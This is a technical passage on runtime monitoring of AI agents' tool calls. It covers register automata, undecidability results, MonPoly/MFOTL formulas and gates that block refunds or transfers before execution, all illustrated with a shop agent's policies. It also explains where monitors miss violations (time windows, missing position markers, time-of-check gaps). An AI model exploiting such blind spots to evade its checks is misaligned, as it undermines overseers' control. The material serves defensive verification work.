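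Aceto and colleagues show how to build optimal monitors for violations when the formula uses only tt, ⟨*b*⟩, ∃, "or" and min, which is the satisfaction fragment without "and". One such formula requires that, before the session ends, the agent refund the first order it reads. The monitor stores the order and reports satisfaction when the refund arrives. If the end event comes first, the requirement can no longer be met, and the monitor reports a violation.

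A run can become unable to satisfy its policy before it ends. For example, if two registers hold the same account and the only remaining transition requires a new value that equals the first register and differs from the second, no event can meet both conditions. For formulas without "and", an algorithm can always determine whether some continuation would satisfy the policy, so the monitor can report a violation as soon as none would.

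The table shows what a general construction can guarantee for each class of formulas. "Optimal" marks the classes in which completeness is impossible for some formulas.

| Formulas | Satisfactions | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| No recursion | Complete | Complete |
| Satisfaction fragment without "and" | Complete | Optimal |
| Satisfaction fragment | Complete | No general method |
| Guarded fragment | Complete | No general method |
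| All formulas without greatest fixed points | Optimal | No general method |

Better engineering cannot supply the missing methods. For formulas with both "and" and recursion, an optimal monitor for violations would have to recognise when no continuation can satisfy the formula, and no algorithm can do that in every case.

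## Questions about a policy that no algorithm can answer

Suppose a developer implements refund-account with a keyed counter of the payments for each order and account. A refund should be a violation when the counter is below one, but the developer types "below zero". The counter starts at zero and only goes up, so the monitor never reports anything. To the shop, this looks the same as a correct monitor watching a well-behaved agent. Analyzing the policy before the agent runs could reveal the mistake.

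Analysing a policy is harder than checking a trace. A recorded trace contains finitely many events and values, so for every policy language discussed here, a program can check whether a finished trace complies. Even if the monitor guesses values, the program only has to try those in the trace and a few stand-ins for all the others. An analysis has to cover every possible trace, and there are infinitely many. For some languages this makes the question undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly for every policy in the language, though a particular policy may still be easy to analyse.

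### Four questions about a policy

Assume that every session closes with an end event, and that an automaton accepts exactly the finished traces that violate the policy. An author's questions about the policy then become questions about the automaton:

| Author's question | Question about automata | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Can the rule ever fire? | Does the automaton accept any trace? | Emptiness |
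| Can any trace comply? | Is there a trace that the automaton does not accept? | Universality |
| Does policy A imply policy B? | Does A's automaton accept every trace that B's automaton accepts? | Inclusion |
| Can the agent still comply from here? | Does the current trace have a continuation that the automaton does not accept? | Prefix problem |

The third row swaps A and B because A implies B when every violation of B also violates A. For example, "one customer per conversation" implies "the latest customer counts", since a conversation with only one customer has no earlier customer to confuse with the latest. The reverse is false because if c204 authenticates, then c311, and the agent reads nothing, the trace complies with the second rule but not the first.

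The prefix problem matters when rules conflict. Suppose one rule requires a message quoting the card number after every payment, and another bans card numbers from messages. An agent that takes no payments complies with both rules. After its first payment, it can no longer comply with both, although it has not yet broken either.

### Searching patterns instead of values

Kaminski and Francez proved in 1994 that an algorithm can always determine whether a register automaton accepts at least one trace. Demri and Lazić worked out how much memory this check needs in *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata*, a study of a temporal logic that can store values.

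Their method replaces the values in the registers with a pattern that records which registers are empty and which hold equal values. Two registers have five patterns: both empty, only the first filled, only the second filled, both filled with equal values, and both filled with different values. Ten registers have 678,570. Because the supply of values is unlimited, suitable values exist for every sequence of patterns that the guards allow. The program therefore only has to search for a path from the start state to the violation state. For same-customer, the path goes from "waiting, *r* empty" to "serving, *r* filled" to "violation, *r* filled", so the rule can fire.

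The search may take exponential time, but its memory grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton. Problems solvable in polynomial memory form the class PSPACE. Demri and Lazić show that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. If the number of registers is fixed, the search takes polynomial time.

For deterministic automata, the same search answers the other questions. Exchanging the accepting and rejecting states gives an automaton that accepts the compliant traces. To check whether policy A implies policy B, a program runs the exchanged version of A's automaton alongside B's and looks for a trace that both accept, which would comply with A but violate B. Only A's automaton has to be deterministic, because B's is used unchanged.

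Nondeterministic automata do not allow this exchange, as the single-refund policy showed. *Determinisability of Register and Timed Automata* (Clemente, Lasota and Piórkowski, 2021) credits Neven, Schwentick and Vianu (2004) with proving that universality, and therefore inclusion, is undecidable for these automata. Demri and Lazić proved that two registers are enough for undecidability. With one register, inclusion is decidable, by an argument that goes back to Kaminski and Francez.

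The table gives the answers for finished traces and automata without guessing. In the last column, both policies have automata of the same kind.

| Automaton for violations | Can it ever fire? | Can any trace comply? | Does A imply B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Decidable, in PSPACE | Decidable, in PSPACE | Decidable, in PSPACE |
| Nondeterministic, one register | Decidable in polynomial time | Decidable | Decidable, not primitive recursive |
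| Nondeterministic, any number of registers | Decidable, PSPACE-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Alternating, one register | Decidable, not primitive recursive | Decidable, not primitive recursive | Decidable, not primitive recursive |
| Alternating, any number of registers | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Deterministic, with two counters that can go up and down | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

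Primitive recursive functions are those a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. They include 2ⁿ, 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and every taller tower of exponents of fixed height. "Not primitive recursive" means that no such function limits the running time of the analysis, so an algorithm exists but comes with no useful guarantee of how soon it will finish.

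The one-register alternating case is decidable because the analysis can tolerate counters that sometimes go up by mistake. Many branches run in parallel, each with one stored value, and the analysis only has to count how many different values occur with each combination of states. Demri and Lazić show that mistaken increases don't change the answer, because they only add branches that must also succeed. Emptiness is decidable for machines with such faulty counters, but not for machines with exact counters, which can simulate any computer program. A second register lets the automaton simulate exact counters, so the problem becomes undecidable. If traces may continue forever, even the one-register alternating case is undecidable.

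### A Turing machine inside a trace

Undecidability here comes from the fact that no algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it ever halts. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer, with a finite program, a tape of cells that each hold a symbol, and a head that sits on one cell. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head, writes a new one, may move the head by one cell, and changes its internal state.

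A trace can record the machine's run as a series of blocks, one for each step. Each block has one event per cell, followed by a marker. The event type gives the cell's symbol and, if the head is there, the machine's state. The event's data value is an identifier for the cell. This machine writes two 1s and halts:

| Block | Event for cell k1 | Event for cell k2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, head here in state A | 0 |
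| 2 | 1 | 0, head here in state B |
| 3 | 1 | 1, head here in state H (halt) |

Now let the policy be that the trace must record a complete, correct run that ends in the halting state. A nondeterministic monitor can find every kind of mistake with at most two registers:

| Mistake | What a run stores |
|---|---|
| The first block is not the machine's starting position, or the trace ends before the machine halts. | Nothing |
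| An identifier occurs twice in a block. | That identifier |
| The next block begins or ends with a different cell. | The first or last identifier |
| Two neighbouring cells are not neighbours in the next block. | Both identifiers |
| A cell has the wrong content in the next block. | Its identifier |

For the last row, the run also needs the old contents of the cell and its two neighbours, because they determine the cell's new content. Only finitely many combinations are possible, so the run can keep these old contents in its state. If block 2 above still showed 0 for k1, the run that stored k1 in block 1 would detect the mistake.

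A finished trace complies exactly when it contains no mistake, so a finished trace that complies must record a run that halts. Blocks can have any length, so if the machine halts, some trace has enough cells to record its run. An algorithm that could tell whether at least one trace complies with this policy could therefore also tell whether the machine halts.

The unlimited supply of identifiers makes this possible. Without them, a finite-state monitor could not match each cell of one block with the cell in the same position in the next, because blocks can be arbitrarily long.

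An alternating automaton can use AND branches to confirm that none of the mistakes occurs. It then accepts some trace exactly when the machine halts, so no algorithm can decide even whether such an automaton can ever fire. Aceto and colleagues prove the corresponding results for their logic of data values. No algorithm can tell whether some trace satisfies a formula in the satisfaction fragment. Even without "and", no algorithm can tell whether every trace satisfies a formula in that fragment.

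### Looking for a deterministic version

Since deterministic automata are easier both to run and to analyse, an author with a nondeterministic one might ask whether a deterministic equivalent exists. Clemente and colleagues establish when an algorithm can answer:

| Given automaton | Registers allowed in the deterministic version | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One register, no guessing | A fixed number *k* | Decidable, not primitive recursive |
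| One register, no guessing | Any number | Undecidable |
| One register with guessing | A fixed number *k* | Undecidable |
| Two or more registers | A fixed number *k* | Undecidable |

These results include the case *k* = 0, where the question is whether a rule over event types, which stores no values, would give the same verdicts. No algorithm can answer even this question for every automaton with two registers.

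A policy author can still prove whether an individual policy has a deterministic register automaton. Clemente and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem that one exists exactly when one nondeterministic automaton accepts the violations and another accepts the compliant traces. For single-refund, the first nondeterministic automaton exists but the second does not, which confirms that the policy has no deterministic register automaton.

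### Monitors that no program can construct

An optimal monitor for violations has to solve the prefix problem, which is why the satisfaction fragment has no general method for building one. Aceto and colleagues prove this by combining two searches:

1. If some trace satisfies a formula in this fragment, finite evidence proves it, so a program that tries all possible evidence eventually finds some.
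2. If no trace satisfies the formula, every trace is hopeless from the start, so an optimal monitor eventually reports a violation on any trace it reads.
3. A program could run both searches side by side, and one of them would always finish. It would then decide whether the formula is satisfiable, which is impossible.

It is also undecidable whether a policy in the full logic is monitorable. Aceto and colleagues use a formula that requires the trace to record the exact run of a given Turing machine. If the machine halts, the complete run is a good prefix. If it never halts, the only compliant trace is infinite, and a mistake could still follow any finite prefix. The policy is therefore monitorable for satisfactions exactly when the machine halts. So no fragment of the logic can both cover every monitorable policy and have an algorithm that determines which formulas belong to it.

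For some policies, every compliant trace contains conclusive evidence of compliance, but no program can always recognise it. One such policy applies to traces that begin with a machine's starting position on some input, and forbids them to go on to record a complete halting run. If the machine halts on that input, every compliant trace must contain a mistake somewhere, which is the evidence of compliance. If the machine never halts, no continuation can record a halting run, so the starting position is already a good prefix. Anyone with a monitor that detected every case of compliance could therefore recognise that a machine never halts by feeding the monitor the machine's correct run and waiting for a positive verdict. But for some machines, no program can recognise every input on which the machine never halts.

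First-order temporal logic, which adds "for all values" and "for some value" to rules about time, has the same difficulty. Aceto and colleagues report that Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013) proved its prefix problem undecidable, so no general algorithm can construct complete monitors for it. That work instead classifies policies by how much of the trace a monitor must store.

### Arithmetic and counters

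Numbers lead to undecidability even without unlimited identifiers. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces*, by Felli, Montali and colleagues, studies rules about a fixed set of numerical variables. Its monitors report whether a rule is currently satisfied or violated, and whether that status is permanent. Suppose invoice numbers must increase and the agent must eventually issue invoice 20. After invoice 18, the rule is currently violated because invoice 20 has not been issued. If the next invoice is 21, the violation becomes permanent.

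Distinguishing the two kinds of violation requires reasoning about every possible continuation. Felli and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this for all rules with lookahead, which means rules that compare values at different steps. They identify several classes for which it is possible:

- Rules without lookahead may use any linear arithmetic within a single step.
- Rules with lookahead may compare two variables, or a variable and a constant, by equality or size. The invoice rule belongs here.
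- Rules about whole numbers may combine equality, comparisons with constants, and remainders, as in calendar calculations.
- Rules may use other linear arithmetic if values depend only on a limited number of earlier steps.

Small extensions to these classes of policy can make these questions undecidable. Rules that check which of two variables is larger keep the questions decidable, but rules that require one to exceed the other by a given amount may not, because their negations can simulate counters. A running total also falls outside these classes, because each new total adds the latest amount to the old one and so depends on every earlier transfer.

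Ray gives the shortest route from counters to undecidability. A two-counter machine has a finite program with only three kinds of instruction: add one to a counter, subtract one from a counter unless it is zero, and halt. Subtraction can lead to a different next instruction when the counter is zero. Such machines can simulate any Turing machine, so no algorithm can tell whether they halt. Ray turns one into a policy as follows:

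1. The automaton has a state for each instruction and two counters that start at zero.
2. Each "tick" event executes the current instruction.
3. The halt instruction is the violation state.
4. A "safe" event leads to a state from which no violation is possible, so some traces always comply.

The rule can fire if and only if the machine halts. This automaton is deterministic and stores no identifiers, so undecidability can arise even without nondeterminism or an unlimited set of data values. Running the automaton as a monitor is still easy, because each event requires at most one test and one change to a counter.

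### A fragment that an algorithm can analyse

For the restricted class of policies mentioned earlier, Ray proves that "can it ever fire?" is in PSPACE. A policy in this class consists of separate deterministic parts, and it reports a violation if any part does. A part can be a register automaton that tests equality, a set of keyed counters with the same rule for every key, or a fixed list of global counters. Several restrictions keep the analysis possible:

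| Restriction | Example of a rule it excludes |
|---|---|
| Counters only go up. | A limit on pending refunds, where the count falls when a refund is complete |
| A test compares one counter, or one counter plus the current amount, with a constant. | Total refunds may not exceed total payments |
| An event reads and changes only the counters of the key it names. | A transfer of unused allowance from one recipient to another |
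| No part can read another part's registers or counters. | A spending cap that depends on which customer a register holds |

Dropping only the second restriction can make the problem undecidable again. The difference between two counters that only go up can still rise and fall, so a rule that compares them can simulate a counter that goes down.

The algorithm reduces each part to a finite search. For register automata, it searches over patterns of equal and different values. For a cap of €500, counted in whole euros, it needs only 502 counter values: 0 to 500, and "above 500". All totals above the cap can share one value because a total can never fall.

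The algorithm needs to track only one recipient, even if the number of recipients is unlimited. A trace violates the policy if it violates any one recipient's cap. Each recipient has a separate counter, so if a trace violates the cap for courier-18, the transfers to courier-18 alone also violate it.

Each of the shop's five policies, on its own, fits the class when it uses the encodings described earlier. The algorithm would also find the faulty refund-account rule, because a counter that starts at zero and never falls cannot be below zero. However, Ray's theorem concerns only whether a rule can fire and does not provide a way to test whether one policy implies another.

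### What policy authors can do

An author can choose a restricted language and have the extractor make a comparison that the language excludes. For example, the shop's database can compare total refunds with total payments and include the result, "within_balance" or "over_balance", in the event. The analysis then treats both results as always possible, so it may conclude that a rule can fire when the real data would never cause it to.

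When comparing two policies, the author should keep the one on the right side deterministic. If the shop wants to know whether its existing policy already covers a proposed rule, the existing policy is A and the proposed rule is B, so only the existing policy needs a deterministic automaton. If the shop wants to check that a replacement is at least as strict as the policy it replaces, the replacement needs the deterministic automaton instead.

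When no complete method exists, a program can search all traces up to a certain length. If the policies only test equality, it can try one trace for each sequence of event types and each pattern of equal and unequal values. With seven event types and one value per event, there are 7⁵ = 16,807 type sequences of length five and 52 value patterns, which makes about 874,000 traces. At length ten, there are about 33 trillion, so the program has to discard beginnings that can't lead to the kind of trace it is looking for. Finding a violation proves that the rule can fire, and finding a trace that violates B but complies with A proves that A does not imply B. If the search finds neither, longer traces of either kind may still exist.

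A policy author can answer some questions immediately with hand-written examples. For each rule, the author can keep one trace that should comply and one that should violate it, and check both after every change to the policy. The faulty refund-account rule would fail this test on a two-event trace: payment(W7731, card-5512), refund(W7731, paypal-9497).

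## First-order temporal logic and monitors that keep tables of values

A program can follow every run of the nondeterministic single-refund monitor by storing each refunded transaction and looking up each new one. A developer could write such a program by hand for every policy, but several tools generate the monitor from a logical formula and keep the values in tables, much as a database does.

### Formulas about values and time

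Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) is a language for such formulas. "First-order" means that a formula can contain "for all values" and "for some value", "temporal" that it can refer to earlier and later events, and "metric" that it can limit the time between them. Basin, Krstić and colleagues, in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, survey more than a decade of tools for this logic, starting with a monitor called MonPoly. Its notation uses words for the operators:

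| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| `refund(t, w, a)` | The current event refunds transaction *t* for order *w* to account *a*. |
| `EXISTS x. α` | α is true for some value *x*. |
| `PREV α` | α was true at the previous event. |
| `ONCE α` | α is true now or was true at some earlier event. |
| `α SINCE β` | β is true now or was true at some earlier event, and α has been true at every event after that one. |
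| `EVENTUALLY[0,10m] α` | α is true now or becomes true within ten minutes. |

Any temporal operator can have a time window in brackets. For example, `ONCE[0,30d] α` means that α was true at some point in the last 30 days.

With a payment event that lists the order and the account, the refund-account policy looks like this:

`ALWAYS FORALL t, w, a. refund(t, w, a) IMPLIES ONCE payment(w, a)`

In words, whenever the agent refunds any transaction for an order *w* to an account *a*, that account must have paid for that order. The single-refund policy is:

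`ALWAYS FORALL t, w, a. refund(t, w, a) IMPLIES NOT PREV ONCE (EXISTS x, y. refund(t, x, y))`

The agent may refund *t* only if no earlier event refunded *t*, whatever the order *x* or account *y*. PREV is necessary because ONCE includes the current event, so without PREV every refund would count as a repeat of itself.

MonPoly looks for violations, so it evaluates the opposite of each rule. It also drops the "for all" at the front, so that the result contains the values that broke the rule:

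| Policy | Formula for a violation |
|---|---|
| refund-account | `refund(t, w, a) AND NOT ONCE payment(w, a)` |
| single-refund | `refund(t, w, a) AND PREV ONCE (EXISTS x, y. refund(t, x, y))` |

### A run on five events

The monitor treats a formula as a tree and evaluates it from the bottom up. A part such as `refund(t, w, a)` gives a table with one row if the current event is a refund, and an empty table otherwise. The parts with ONCE, PREV or SINCE keep their tables from one event to the next. For refund-account, the monitor does the following at each event:

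1. If the event is a payment, it adds the order and account to the table for `ONCE payment(w, a)`.
2. If the event is a refund, it puts the transaction, order and account in a one-row table.
3. It deletes the refund row if the payment table has a row with the same order and account. Database developers call this an anti-join.
4. It returns whatever is left as a violation.

For single-refund, the monitor uses an ordinary join to keep the refund row only if the transaction was already in the table of refunds before this event.

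| Event | Payment table | Refunded before this event | Refund-account violation | Single-refund violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| payment(W7731, card-5512) | (W7731, card-5512) | none | none | none |
| payment(W8802, card-9040) | (W7731, card-5512), (W8802, card-9040) | none | none | none |
| refund(T901, W7731, card-5512) | unchanged | none | none | none |
| refund(T902, W8802, card-5512) | unchanged | T901 | (T902, W8802, card-5512) | none |
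| refund(T901, W7731, card-5512) | unchanged | T901, T902 | none | (T901, W7731, card-5512) |

At the fourth event, W8802 and card-5512 are both in the payment table, but in different rows. No row matches the refund, so the monitor returns the refund's values, and the shop can see which refund to reverse. In a case study on the Internet Computer, a network of more than 1,200 machines, Basin and colleagues found that engineers value detailed reports because the details help them find the cause of a violation.

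MonPoly allows several events to share one position in the log. A table is a set, so two identical refunds at the same position become one row, and the monitor does not detect the repeat. The recorder should therefore give each agent event its own position.

Not every table grows. Here is a violation of same-customer if the latest authenticated customer counts:

`read_order(w, o) AND ((NOT EXISTS x. authenticate(x)) SINCE authenticate(c)) AND NOT o = c`

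The middle part is true only for the customer *c* who authenticated most recently. Each authentication deletes the old row and adds a new one, so the table never has more than one row. The monitor stores no more customer numbers than the automaton with one register.

### Keeping the tables finite

Suppose a manager has to approve every refund. A developer might write the violation as follows:

`refund(t, w, a) AND NOT ONCE approve(m, t)`

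If nobody has approved the refund of T901, this formula is true for every possible manager *m*, including names that no manager has. The result would have infinitely many rows. The developer wants to know only that no manager approved the refund, so the "for some manager" belongs inside the NOT:

`refund(t, w, a) AND NOT ONCE (EXISTS m. approve(m, t))`

Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, make the same repair to a rule that a manager must approve each published report within six days. MonPoly's automatic rewriting could not fix that formula, so they rewrote it by hand. The tool does check every formula before it starts, and it points out the part that could produce an infinite table. These are the main requirements:

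| Formula | Requirement |
|---|---|
| `α AND NOT β` | Every variable in β also occurs in α. |
| `α OR β` | Both sides have the same variables. |
| `α SINCE β` | Every variable in α also occurs in β. |
| `EVENTUALLY[0,b] α` | The time limit *b* is finite. |

The variables that count here are those without their own EXISTS. For example, the shop might want to find refunds for a suspicious order or to a suspicious account:

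`refund(t, w, a) AND (bad_order(w) OR bad_account(a))`

This fails the requirement for OR, because a suspicious order *w* makes the bracket true together with any account at all. Distributing the AND gives an equivalent formula that MonPoly accepts:

`(refund(t, w, a) AND bad_order(w)) OR (refund(t, w, a) AND bad_account(a))`

Such rewriting is difficult when a formula contains temporal operators. Basin and colleagues describe a separate program, MFOTL2RANF, that translates any MFOTL formula into the required form and reports when the result would be infinite. They leave open whether it can be extended to inequalities and totals.

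The time limit on EVENTUALLY bounds how far past an event the monitor must read before it can give a verdict. If every payment needs a confirmation within ten minutes, MonPoly delays its verdict until the log contains a timestamp past that deadline. Like the monitor without a timer described earlier, it gives no verdict if the agent produces no more events. When replaying a recorded log, MonPoly adds a final position with the largest possible timestamp, so every deadline expires. This assumes that nothing happened after the log ended.

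MonPoly avoids the undecidable prefix problem described earlier by accepting only rules that must hold at every event and evaluating them only at positions it has already read. It does not check whether the agent can still comply, so when two rules conflict, it reports a violation only after the agent has broken one of them.

### Time windows

*Efficient runtime verification of first-order temporal properties* notes that rules about event types alone need only a fixed amount of memory. For a formula such as `ONCE payment(w, a)`, memory can grow in proportion to the length of the trace. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008) prove in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* that, under an additional restriction, their monitor's memory grows at most polynomially with the number of values in the trace so far.

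A time window sets a tighter limit. The following formula reports a second refund within 30 days of the first:

`refund(t, w, a) AND ONCE(0,30d] (EXISTS x, y. refund(t, x, y))`

The round bracket before the zero excludes events with the current timestamp, including the refund itself. PREV would be wrong because it would count the 30 days back from the previous event.

The table now stores the date of each refund. At every event, the monitor deletes the rows that are more than 30 days old before it looks for a match:

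| Date | Refund | Earlier refunds still in the table | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | T901 | none | No violation |
| 20 September | T902 | T901 (1 September) | No violation |
| 5 October | T901 | T902 (20 September) | No violation reported |
| 10 October | T902 | T902 (20 September), T901 (5 October) | Violation |

On 5 October, the monitor misses a real double refund because the first refund was 34 days earlier, outside the 30-day window. But the window keeps the table at about 30,000 rows for a shop with 1,000 refunds a day, no matter how long the monitor runs. Without it, the table would have 365,000 rows after a year and would keep growing.

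With the same window in refund-account, a refund to the correct card is a violation if the payment is more than 30 days old. The shop wants this if it accepts returns for only 30 days.

SINCE can remove old values without missing anything. Assume again that the extractor produces an event sent(*k*) for each value in an outgoing message, and that the log records when a partner site revokes a credential. A leak of a credential that still works is then:

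`sent(k) AND ((NOT revoke(k)) SINCE read_credential(k))`

The monitor deletes each credential from its table when the site revokes it.

Some newer tools for agents have no temporal operators. FORGE, for example, uses Datalog, a rule language without a built-in notion of time. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which introduces FORGE, suggests adding operators like those of MFOTL so that policy writers could state rate limits without handling timestamps themselves.

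### Adding up transfers

Recipient-cap needs a sum. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, extended MFOTL with sums, counts, averages, minimums and maximums. In MonPoly's notation, a violation of the €500 cap is:

`(s <- SUM v; r ONCE[0,1d) (transfer(r, v) AND tp(i))) AND s > 500`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `ONCE[0,1d) (...)` | Collect the transfers of the last 24 hours. |
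| `tp(i)` | Store each transfer's position *i* in the log. |
| `s <- SUM v; r` | Add up the amounts *v* separately for each recipient *r*, and call the total *s*. |
| `s > 500` | Keep the recipients whose total exceeds €500. |

The position looks superfluous, but the formula gives wrong totals without it. Suppose the agent sends courier-18 €300 twice:

| Formula | Rows for courier-18 | Total | Result |
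|---|---|---|---|
| Without `tp(i)` | (€300) | €300 | Missed violation |
| With `tp(i)` | (€300, position 1), (€300, position 2) | €600 | Violation |

The formula also measures 24 hours back from the current event, whereas the shop's policy concerns a calendar day. A transfer of €300 at 23:00 and another of €250 at 01:00 would violate the formula but not the policy. If the recorder adds the date to each transfer event, the formula can group transfers by recipient and date to match the policy.

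Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu illustrate a longer window with a withdrawal limit of $10,000 in 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, and MonPoly returns (12000, Alice). Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60. His total is $11,000, but the withdrawals are 40 days apart, so he complies.

The monitor can keep a running total for each recipient, adding each new transfer and subtracting each one that leaves the window, so it doesn't have to add up the whole window at every event. These totals resemble Ray's keyed counters, except that they also go down. The monitor has to store the individual transfers to know what to subtract.

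### One small monitor per identifier

Parametric trace slicing avoids tables by splitting the trace. For single-refund, each transaction gets a slice containing only its own events, and a small monitor checks each slice without using any values. In the five-event run, the slice for T901 contains two refunds, which is a violation, and the slice for T902 contains one. For refund-account, each combination of order and account gets a slice. The slice for W8802 and card-5512 contains a refund but no payment, so its monitor reports a violation. The earlier suggestion to run a separate copy of the same-customer automaton for each conversation uses the same idea.

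Schneider, Basin and colleagues explain in *Scalable Online First-Order Monitoring* that this method handles only rules that begin with "for all" and contain no time limits. They add that the number of slices can grow exponentially with the number of values.

Quantified event automata generalise the method. A policy author writes an automaton for one combination of values and puts "for all" or "for some" in front of each variable, which allows rules such as "for every refund, some manager has approved it".

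Slicing still causes problems for rules about the next event, because it removes events. Suppose the event right after a refund must be a confirmation for the same order. If the agent refunds W7731, reads W8802 and then confirms W7731, it has broken the rule. But the slice for W7731 does not contain the read, so the refund and the confirmation appear consecutive.

### Sets as decision diagrams

DejaVu is a monitor that represents sets of values as binary decision diagrams instead of tables. A binary decision diagram is a graph of yes-or-no tests on bits. To use one, a monitor gives each value a binary code:

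| Value | Code |
|---|---|
| T901 | 00 |
| T902 | 01 |
| T903 | 10 |
| Every value not seen so far | 11 |

The set of T901 and T902 then needs only a test of whether the first bit is 0. Swapping "yes" and "no" gives the set of all other values, including T903 and infinitely many unseen ones. The monitor can therefore handle NOT without an author having to rewrite formulas to keep tables finite.

Basin and colleagues report that the time and memory decision diagrams use can be unpredictable, because it depends on the order in which the diagram tests the bits. None of the tools in their survey that use decision diagrams can compute totals. Schneider and colleagues report that DejaVu accepts only formulas that refer to the past and have no time windows, and that it outputs the position of a violation but not the values involved.

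*Reelay* (Ulus, 2026) presents a newer monitor that also uses decision diagrams but does support time windows. Its formulas can refer only to the past, and its variables can stand only for text values, which it compares for equality. Ulus writes that MonPoly restricts "for all" and "for some" to finite domains, but MonPoly's developers say that the domain is infinite and only the tables have to be finite. The shop can therefore keep issuing new transaction numbers under either tool.

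Reelay was designed for machines that report their current state, so a field keeps its last value until a new message changes it. This is risky for an agent's events. If a refund event lacks its account field, Reelay fills in the account from the preceding payment, and a refund to the wrong account could pass the check.

### Comparison with register automata

The table assumes that the extractor lists the values in outgoing messages.

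| Monitor | Which of the five policies | Memory | What the author writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic register automaton | same-customer | Fixed | States, guards and updates |
| One monitor per identifier | All, if each copy can keep a running total | Grows with the number of copies | A small automaton, and the values to split by |
| Tables (MonPoly) | All | Grows with the stored values, unless a window or SINCE removes them | A formula that keeps every table finite |
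| Decision diagrams (DejaVu) | All except recipient-cap | Grows, and is hard to predict | A formula about the past |

Following all the runs of a nondeterministic register automaton also takes growing memory, and no such automaton can confirm that every payment in a closed batch went to an approved account. MonPoly can, because it stores the whole approved list. For a single batch, this formula becomes true at the closing event if the batch complies:

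`close_payments() AND NOT ONCE (EXISTS a. pay(a) AND NOT ONCE approve(a))`

Formulas are much shorter than lists of transitions, but mistakes in them are easier to overlook. MonPoly detects a variable that could take infinitely many values, but not a missing PREV, which turns every refund into a violation, or a missing `tp(i)`, which hides repeated transfers of the same amount. Analysis before deployment can't replace testing either, because no algorithm can determine for every MFOTL formula whether any trace satisfies it, although such an algorithm exists for deterministic register automata.

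### MonPoly's development and speed

MonPoly's algorithm, published in 2008, extends an earlier method for checking rules about the history of a database. The developers first wrote it in Java, then rewrote it in OCaml. In 2014, MonPoly came second in the offline track of the first runtime verification competition. Its developers have used MFOTL to formalise a substantial part of the GDPR. C-Trace's researchers wrote one version of their policy in the same logic.

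MonPoly's developers built VeriMon, a monitor with a machine-checked proof of correctness, because they had found various errors in MonPoly's code over the years. Schneider and Traytel (2019), in *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, verified a simplified version of MonPoly's algorithm with the proof assistant Isabelle. They found several errors in unverified tools by comparing them with the verified monitor on random inputs. The proof covers the algorithm but not the code that reads formulas and logs, which VeriMon takes from MonPoly. It also can't show that a formula expresses what the shop meant. VeriMon is often slower than MonPoly, so a developer might use it to test a faster monitor.

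The 2015 paper by Basin and colleagues measured MonPoly's speed on artificial logs of 500 users who each made about five withdrawals a day. The formula limited each user's withdrawals to $10,000 in 31 days. The researchers compared MonPoly with STREAM, a system for querying live data, and with the database PostgreSQL, on a desktop computer:

| Days in log | Withdrawals | STREAM | MonPoly | PostgreSQL |
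|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 million | 8 s | 9 s | 76 s |
| 1,200 | 3 million | 11 s | 29 s | 610 s |
| 2,000 | 5 million | 14 s | 48 s | 1,650 s |

MonPoly processed the longest log at about 100,000 withdrawals a second and used less than 50 MB of memory. Its running time grew in proportion to the log's length, whereas PostgreSQL's grew much faster because it does not use the order of events. STREAM was faster than MonPoly but failed on two of the paper's six policies.

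MonPoly's speed depends as much on the formula as on the log. The slowest of the six formulas counted how often each user's withdrawals reached twice that user's recent average. With only 100 users, MonPoly took 395 seconds to process a million withdrawals, or about 2,500 a second.

A much larger test used real logs from Google, containing 26 billion events from about 35,000 computers over two years. The researchers checked policies such as time limits on login tokens. They split the log into 10,000 overlapping parts and ran MonPoly on 1,000 computers. Each policy took between 2 and 12 hours to check.

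These measurements are all total times for finished logs. A gate has to return its verdict before each call runs, so the longest delay for a single event matters more than the average.

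## Blocking an action before it is executed

If a monitor reports a double refund after the payment service has sent the money, the shop still has to get the money back. A gate prevents the loss by checking each call before the tool runs.

### The gate's cycle

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe the work of a gate as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing:

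1. The wrapper around the tool holds the proposed call, and the extractor turns it into an event.
2. The monitor computes the state it would be in after this event but does not store it yet.
3. If that state is the violation state, the gate refuses the call, discards the computed state and tells the agent why.
4. Otherwise the tool runs, and the monitor stores the new state.

For recipient-cap, discarding the computed state means that a refused transfer leaves the day's total unchanged.

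The evaluation can also use data from outside the trace. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studies gates that read an airline's database before a call that would change it, for example to check whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation. The gates never write to the database or use a language model.

However, the data can change between the check and the moment the tool acts. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes combining the two tools involved into one, so that the agent can't pause between them. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), this measure and two others together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks.

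A gate can also repeat the check at the moment of writing. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long et al., 2026) compares two ways to do this for an agent about to promote a data snapshot it has read as validated. If the gate only checks that the snapshot's version number is unchanged, it blocks the promotion even after a harmless audit update. If it rechecks the snapshot's eligibility, it blocks the promotion only when the change matters, such as after a failed validation.

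### What to record, and when

The gate has to update the monitor only with actions that succeeded. If it also records refused or failed refunds, the monitor classifies a legitimate second attempt as a repeat, as in the earlier examples.

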